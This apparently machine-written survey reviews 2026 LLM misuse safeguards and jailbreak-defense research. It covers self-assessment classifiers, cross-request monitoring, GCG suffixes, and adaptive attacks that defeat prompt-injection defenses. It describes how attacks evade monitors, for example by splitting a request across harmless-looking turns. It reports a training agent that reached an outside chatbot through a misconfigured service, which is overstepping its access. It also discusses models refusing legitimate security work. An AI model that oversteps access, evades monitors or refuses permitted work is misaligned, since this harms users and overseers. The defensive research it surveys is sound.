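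Such a system can work quickly. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The agent was misbehaving by itself, so this was not misuse, but the delay matters for misuse because one of the intruders in Anthropic's 2026 cases needed only about three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems. Detection in 15 minutes would have left time to interrupt him, but a further delay of two and a half hours would have left almost none.

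### Self-assessment, step by step

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each of them a Claude model that it has prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation while the conversation continues. These are guard models in the line of Llama Guard. Since June 2026 the company has also used self-assessment, which needs no separate model. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Claude responds to the user as usual.
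2. The system appends a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused.
4. Claude also gives the conversation a priority score for human review and explains the assessment in one sentence.

The assessments take little extra computation because the conversation is already in Claude's KV cache. If the instruction and the assessment together take 100 tokens, then in the 200-step agent session from the earlier estimate, 200 assessments would add 20,000 tokens, or 5% of the length of the record.

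Self-assessment's chat-era ancestor is self-evaluation, as in the Self-Eval defense that Mia and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 onward in which a language model monitors its own behavior. The main difference is that Self-Eval withholds an answer judged harmful, whereas Claude, according to the published description of self-assessment, rates a conversation after it has responded.

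On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human experts. Misuse that both models miss does not lower self-assessment's score, and some of its apparent false positives may be misuse that the classifier missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

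A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in 14 would be correct. Reviewers can still use the flagged conversations if they start with those that have the highest priority scores. Anthropic also uses the results to improve its other classifiers.

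### When the judge is the model that was persuaded

Claude's self-assessment has an obvious weakness, since a user who has talked Claude into helping may also have convinced it that the help is harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model understands less of the conversation, but the jailbreak or invented persona that persuaded the main model has not worked on it. O'Shei expects operators to keep both kinds of check, along with fixed limits that no model can be argued out of.

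Earlier experiments suggest that the problem limits self-checking but doesn't make it useless. In the BELLS tests, models often answered requests they had classified as harmful, so a model that has complied may still recognize the harm when asked. In Mia and colleagues' tests, Self-Eval roughly halved the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama, but many still succeeded.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by not relying on the assessment alone. Zhang and colleagues call the assessment preliminary and describe it as an additional layer, so separate classifiers can still catch a conversation that Claude wrongly rates as safe. They also argue that the assessments improve as the models become more capable. That is an advantage over a small guard model that its developer rarely updates, but Claude is still not independent of the conversation it judges.

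The weakness could also exist despite the 78% detection rate. Claude records whether it refused, so the flagged conversations presumably include many refusals, which are easy to assess because Claude has already recognized the harm. If refusals made up 60% of the conversations flagged by the stronger classifier, and self-assessment caught 95% of them, it would have caught only about 53% of the conversations in which Claude complied. The detection rate among successful jailbreaks alone would test O'Shei's objection much better.

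### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Some businesses use Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the replies. Its older safeguards for these customers checked each request separately and could not connect one with another. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included an operation against about 50 organizations. In that operation, an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Individual requests from such an operation can look harmless.

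*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic released in public beta in November 2026. The customer stores all inputs and outputs in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems search this material for patterns across requests. If they find one, they create a Safety Case, an alert that the customer's security team can retrieve and investigate. The alert contains no prompts or responses, and employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

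No chat-era defense checked for patterns across requests. The closest earlier system is the hierarchical summarization that Sumers and colleagues built for computer use. Anthropic's own reviewers read the evidence from that system, but under the new arrangement the customer is responsible for the review.

This works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a company's API key, its security team can recognize activity that no employee started and check whether a supposed penetration test was authorized. It works much less well when the customer is malicious, because a front company would receive the warnings about its own attacks. Anthropic also doesn't train its classifiers on this data, so an attack found there cannot directly improve other customers' protection.

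### Google and the developers of open models

Google combines linear probes, classifiers that detect planted instructions, warnings placed around retrieved material, and requests for user confirmation. The classifiers and warnings have clear counterparts among chat-era defenses, but the confirmation requests, like Auto-Review, do not.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce such checks, because whoever runs the model decides what to put around it. Meta has published Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which operators can add to protect their own products, but someone who intends to misuse the model can leave them out. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) notes that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have far fewer restrictions than Western commercial models, and that users can also strip the safety training from a published model. A model's lack of dangerous knowledge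 is therefore the protection most likely to survive publication.

### What became of each component

| Component | Chat-era form | Form in 2026 | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | No known use by a frontier developer; ZeroClaw offers a related filter as an option | Catches unadapted gibberish suffixes; misses fluent attacks |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites every user message | No known use by a frontier developer | Reduced injections in retrieved documents in Pai's test; adaptive attacks defeat it |
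| Refusal training | Learns from labeled answers | Learns to reason about a written policy; training against jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests |
| Guard model | Judges one prompt or reply | Classifiers for particular harms; exchange classifiers | Anthropic's latest CBRN system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Cascade | Passes flagged text to a second defense | Topic classifier or probe, then a larger model | Google's test cascade had a lower error than the large model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost |
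| Self-evaluation | Model checks its answer | Self-assessment after each response | Flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Review of proposed actions | None | Auto-Review in Codex | No published detection rate for misuse |
| Monitoring across requests | None | Account investigations; Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Individual cases of disrupted operations; few error rates |

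The evidence in the last column varies greatly in quality. The CBRN result comes from people who tried to break a finished system, while the self-assessment figures come from a comparison with another classifier. Rates in different rows therefore cannot be compared to determine which component contributes most.

No frontier developer appears to have reported using a perplexity filter or a paraphraser on production traffic, but some may do so. Companies have reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, and a large classifier could use perplexity as one of many undisclosed signals.

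Hidden use of paraphrasing on user messages is less likely, because customers would notice the damage to file names and commands.

### Safeguards that did not come from chat defenses

Many of the other safeguards come from older practices in computer security and online services. Banks and social networks were closing fraudulent accounts long before chatbots existed, and AI companies now do the same. Anthropic also shares information about attackers with the authorities and other companies. A ban blocks all later requests from the account, however well disguised they are, but the user may return with another account or a stolen API key.

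Identity checks depend on who is making a request rather than what it says. They are especially useful when the same command can be a security test or an attack. They still rely on approved users to behave honestly and keep their accounts secure.

Limits on an agent's tools work without any judgment about the user's purpose. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack a stranger's server, whatever the user prompts it to do. But the restriction removes much of the agent's value, and someone misusing an agent on their own computer controls most of these limits.

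Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to leave the model with less harmful knowledge to reveal. A jailbreak can make the model more likely to help, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned. The protection is weaker in an agent with a search tool, which may retrieve the missing information. It is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, where a model that knows little about attacks is less able to prevent them.

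Companies have also adopted bug bounties. Anthropic has a program on HackerOne for potential cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The company acknowledges that developers have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Two companies could therefore each report one new jailbreak, even if one jailbreak produced a harmless fragment of code and the other produced a working attack.

### Blocked security work

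Cybersecurity is also where false alarms cause the strongest complaints. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, uses "safety penalty" to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining an exploit or making disguised malware readable. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Hugging Face could switch at short notice because hosting open models is its business. Bianco argues that most organizations could not, and recommends that they measure how often their models refuse and prepare an alternative.

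A low average false-positive rate does not resolve this complaint. Malware analysts, like biologists facing Anthropic's CBRN classifiers, work mostly with text that is likely to trigger a classifier.

Bianco also argues that attackers avoid the penalty by using open models with few restrictions. This is partly true, but the operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 show that many attackers still wanted Claude, and some stole API keys to get it. Strict filters on commercial models prevent less harm than before if open models have closed most of the gap in ability, as Bianco believes. But if the gap is still large for long autonomous attacks, pushing attackers toward weaker models is worthwhile.

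OpenAI has responded by giving vetted users more access. Its Daybreak program gives approved defenders stronger cyber capabilities, and Rosalind is a similar program for life sciences researchers. In August 2026 it launched GPT-5.6 Cyber and a two-tier access program for security work. OpenAI's *Security* page lists an extension, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, from September 3. Anthropic similarly lets some vetted organizations use models without its CBRN classifiers.

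Vetted access helps most when an organization has arranged it before an emergency. A small company that discovers an intruder may have no approved account and no time to apply. Approval also leaves the final decision with the provider, whereas Bianco wants defenders to decide what their own tools may do. Defenders would then need a model they can run themselves or a provider that promises not to refuse their requests.

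### What remains undisclosed

Published accounts rarely give the thresholds of production classifiers, how often account investigations lead to false accusations, or how much legitimate security work the filters block. OpenAI's account of blocking safeguards doesn't give outsiders enough information to calculate what share of misuse the safeguards stop. It is unclear whether Anthropic learns when a customer ignores a Safety Case under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

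A good error rate also doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap between May 2025 and April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). The tests of the classifiers' robustness did not apply to any of those chats, though contractors may be less likely than the general public to seek a weapon.

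Outside researchers have limited means to check the companies' claims. CeSIA's *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) says its researchers had no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems and calls for more study of them. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that outside parties test OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse, and government testers have had detailed access to Anthropic's classifiers.

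*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes how a developer could turn such tests into an estimate of risk. Testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters the result into a model of how much the AI would help people who want to cause harm. Anthropic has published a measurement of this kind, the hours that testers spent on jailbreaks of its CBRN classifiers. For account monitoring, the equivalent would be how long a skilled attacker can keep working before a ban and how soon they can resume under another identity.

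## Adversarial suffixes in academic defense papers after 2024

Suffix attacks still appear in defense papers because university groups can download an open model and run GCG, which searches for a string of gibberish to append to a harmful request. Few of these groups can pay for the kind of testing Anthropic did, which measured its classifiers partly by the hours that outside testers needed to break them. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign, however, used a cover story and ordinary technical requests instead of suffixes.

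### How common the suffix test still is

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many recent defense papers test against suffixes, but surveys do count the attacks. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attacks. Nine belong to GCG's family, which uses gradients, token probabilities or similar scores to guide a search. The family accounts for six of the 17 attacks from 2024 but only one of the eight from 2025.

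The larger catalog by Mia and colleagues lists 116 attacks, about 20 of which search for or generate suffixes. At least 11 of those were published in 2025 or 2026, so researchers are still developing suffix attacks. Neither list shows how often defenders use suffix attacks, because GCG is one entry no matter how many papers test against it.

The table gives a rough idea of recent practice. It covers seven studies from 2025 and 2026, most of which compare or re-test existing defenses. This is a convenience sample of work relevant to other questions about these defenses, and it is far too small and unsystematic to give a percentage for the field.

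| Study | Attacks | Suffix search | Target models | User turns | Agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Planted instructions, strings adapted to each defense | Yes | Vicuna-7B, Llama 3 8B | One | Yes |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, people | For one of 12 defenses | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and others | Mostly one | For eight of 12 |
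| Mia and colleagues | Nine jailbreaks | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly one | Yes |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | 13 jailbreaks | Probably | 10 models | One or several | No |
| Hong, Wu and colleagues | 20 jailbreaks | Probably | 11 models | One | No |
| Pratap and colleagues | 100 fluent public prompts | No | Six open models | One or several | No |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Eight types of jailbreak | Unclear | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | Several | No |

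At least three of the seven papers used a suffix search, and none relied on it alone. Only Zhan and colleagues used optimized strings to make an agent call a tool. Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on an agent with tools, but the judge assessed the agent's final answer rather than its tool calls.

### Why researchers keep using it

Defense papers still use adversarial suffixes partly because the attack code is public. In the list by Xu, Hu and colleagues, eight of the nine attacks in GCG's family have published code, compared with three of the five multi-turn attacks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) packages 12 attack algorithms, six datasets and 13 judges in one toolbox, so a new research group can start from working software.

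Earlier results give researchers another incentive to test against GCG. Anyone who proposes an alternative to SmoothLLM will want to compare the two, and the existing numbers are for GCG. Reviewers probably expect this comparison too, although nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

Such comparisons are less reliable than they look. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu et al., 2025) notes that an attack success rate depends on the model, the attack and defense settings, the sample of requests and the judge. In its tests, changing only the judge's description of the harmful behavior changed the measured success rate for identical outputs. *AdversariaLLM* adds that existing attack implementations often contain bugs. Two columns of results labeled "GCG" may therefore come from different attacks.

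Suffixes also suit research groups with small budgets. Finding one suffix can take 256,000 trials, but a group can run them on its own processors against a small model. The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used needs at most 800 queries to the target, but it relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the candidates, which a university would have to pay for. Reusing a file of old suffixes costs almost nothing, but it is the least informative test.

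Because GCG needs gradients, researchers have to run it on open models, and they often test a small one in place of the commercial systems people use. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 47% drew conclusions about some models from tests on others, and 73.6% did not identify their models precisely enough. These papers cover more than jailbreaks, but researchers who test suffixes on only one 7-billion-parameter model can also easily make the mistake of generalizing to other models.

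Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) acknowledge such practical constraints in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They still conclude that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare defenses fairly.

### What a low score can hide

In the 2026 re-test by Mia and colleagues, GCG never succeeded on undefended Llama, so the test couldn't show whether any defense helped. GCG also scored 0% against fifteen of the sixteen defenses, while SmoothLLM, which its designers tested mainly against GCG, let through one attack in 50. Testing with GCG alone would have made those fifteen defenses look perfect, but two of them let through most of AutoDAN's readable prompts. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusals, let through 66%, and RPO, which adds an optimized safety text to the prompt, let through 64%.

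Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, traced such failures to the conditions each defense needs to work. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six defenses on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent and had not been adapted to the defenses.

Each defense was tested against a prediction of what the data should look like if its assumption was false. For example, if the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, the attack success rate shouldn't depend on how many tokens erase-and-check deletes, and the rate was identical at every depth. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials. SmoothLLM's random characters increased the attacks' success.

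Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that adds up evidence over a conversation:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than an ordinary conversation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total G passes a threshold. If a user splits a request into turns that each look harmless, ℓᵢ stays near or below zero, so the total doesn't grow. The monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

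That result is evidence against this scoring rule more than against monitoring a sequence. The original proposal for sequential monitors did not specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard statistical method. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught nearly all harmful sessions but raised many false alarms.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

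The most extensive test of published defenses against adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks.
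- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON concludes that the retrieved text caused it.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the defended system's responses, and used the best texts to propose better ones. Depending on the defense, the proposals came from people, gradient methods, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which a model rewrote earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for text and used them against only one defense, RPO.

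Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases and against Circuit Breakers in 100%. GCG succeeded against RPO in 96% of cases, but Mia and colleagues measured 0% for the same attack and defense on Llama 3.1. The two tests used different models and setups, so neither GCG result measures the strength of RPO alone.

The researchers tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack text with the evolutionary search. The last column gives the share of tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

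| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
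| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini without a defense, as GCG did against Llama. Any defense tested against the fixed attack would have looked perfect, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness, but in their GPT-5 Mini results, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, an operator couldn't rely on a defense that fails about half the time.

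More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. These figures count a single success as a failure of the defense, so they don't show how much work it took. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six for an even chance of success without MELON and about 170 with it.

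MELON lowered this rate on five of six models, but the competition measures effort only roughly. On five of six models, attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the participants' skill and persistence must have varied between challenges.

Ten of the twelve defenses concern planted instructions or attempts to divert a model from its task. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers address users who want harmful help, so only those two provide direct evidence about misuse.

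### Why images were easier

Several of these researchers had spent years testing image classifiers, where an attacker's task has an exact definition. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker must

find δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

An adversarial attack on an image classifier may change each pixel value only within a set limit, and it succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong label. In a paper now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent definition, because an attacker may write anything and nobody has formally defined "harmful".

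Researchers ask another language model to judge the replies, which can distort the results. A defense that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the two make the same mistakes. Usefulness is also harder to measure than for an image classifier, which has one accuracy score, because a defense might damage any of a language model's countless uses.

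With images, following the gradient reliably found stronger attacks than people could. This works less well with text, which consists of separate tokens, so a small step along the gradient doesn't usually lead to another valid text. Rando and colleagues describe gradient search on text as close to random and note that people still find the best attacks. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists. Commercial models also change without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

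Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slow progress should be expected. Another is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying images correctly, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that a user can get the same knowledge by asking harmless-looking subquestions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They respond that average resistance has improved much more than resistance to the strongest attacks.

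They also consider whether layered safeguards might make failures rare enough. They accept that these protect users but object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous testing. Anthropic's tests partly answer this objection. Measuring how many hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak doesn't require a formal definition of every attack, and the result bears directly on how much protection a safeguard gives. But only the company can easily repeat such a test, and the result depends on whom it recruits.

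### The case for suffix tests

Rando and colleagues' argument also gives suffix tests a legitimate purpose. They recommend that researchers trying to understand robustness work on narrow, well-defined problems, and that each paper state whether it aims for scientific understanding or real-world security. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case. A 20-token suffix on a fixed open model is about as close as jailbreak research gets to the 8/255 limit. Another group can run the same code on the same weights, but can't exactly repeat a competition among 500 people.

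The GCG result against RPO is useful because a successful search proves that a weakness exists. But the result is a lower bound on the actual risk, and treating it as an estimate is a mistake.

The threat is realistic for some operators, such as a business that builds its chatbot on a model with published weights. An attacker can download the same weights, use them to search for a suffix, and paste it into the business's chat window. Someone who misuses their own copy of the model has less use for a suffix, because they can remove the safety training instead.

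Searches over tokens still work. Random-token attacks hijacked Gemini 2.0 Flash in about two-thirds of cases, and adapted searches still succeeded under the n-gram limit on unusual text.

Adaptive attacks don't have to use GCG. Google's team tried it early in the Gemini work but dropped it because the team's other attacks were more efficient. A defense paper that uses GCG as its only adaptive attack is therefore relying on a method that a well-equipped team abandoned.

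Testing defenses against a wider range of attacks makes an evaluation better but still leaves it incomplete. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defenses and found that their performance varied greatly with the style of jailbreak. Simple baselines were competitive with many elaborate defenses on unfamiliar attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons consistently found no single best defense but did not systematically test defenses in combination, which is how companies deploy them.

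### What would help someone who guards an agent

Hong, Wu and colleagues attach five things to every result: the model, attack, defense, data and judge. For an agent, a defense paper would also need to report:

1. **The undefended rate.** It should appear beside the defended rate for every attack, with the number of cases, so that readers can tell whether there was anything to stop.
2. **The attacker's position and budget.** The paper should state whether the attacker is the user or a third party, what feedback the attacker received and how many attempts were allowed. It should give the higher of the static and adaptive success rates.
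3. **The point of intervention.** A check on the user's message, a tool result, a proposed call or the final answer protects different things. The test should record which harmful actions the tools carried out, including those before a refusal.
4. **Harm spread over several requests.** At least some attacks should divide the task among turns or sessions, with no single request that gives it away.
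5. **Damage to ordinary work.** The harmless material should include code, logs and structured data. The paper should report false alarms per check and per session, and how many tasks the agent still completes.
6. **Cost over a full session.** Added time and tokens should cover sessions of a stated length, with any repeated reading of earlier steps included.

For a coding agent that works through 200 steps, a defense with a weaker GCG score could be the better choice if its paper reported the figures an operator needs to work out how many sessions the defense would interrupt and whether it would act before the agent deleted a file.
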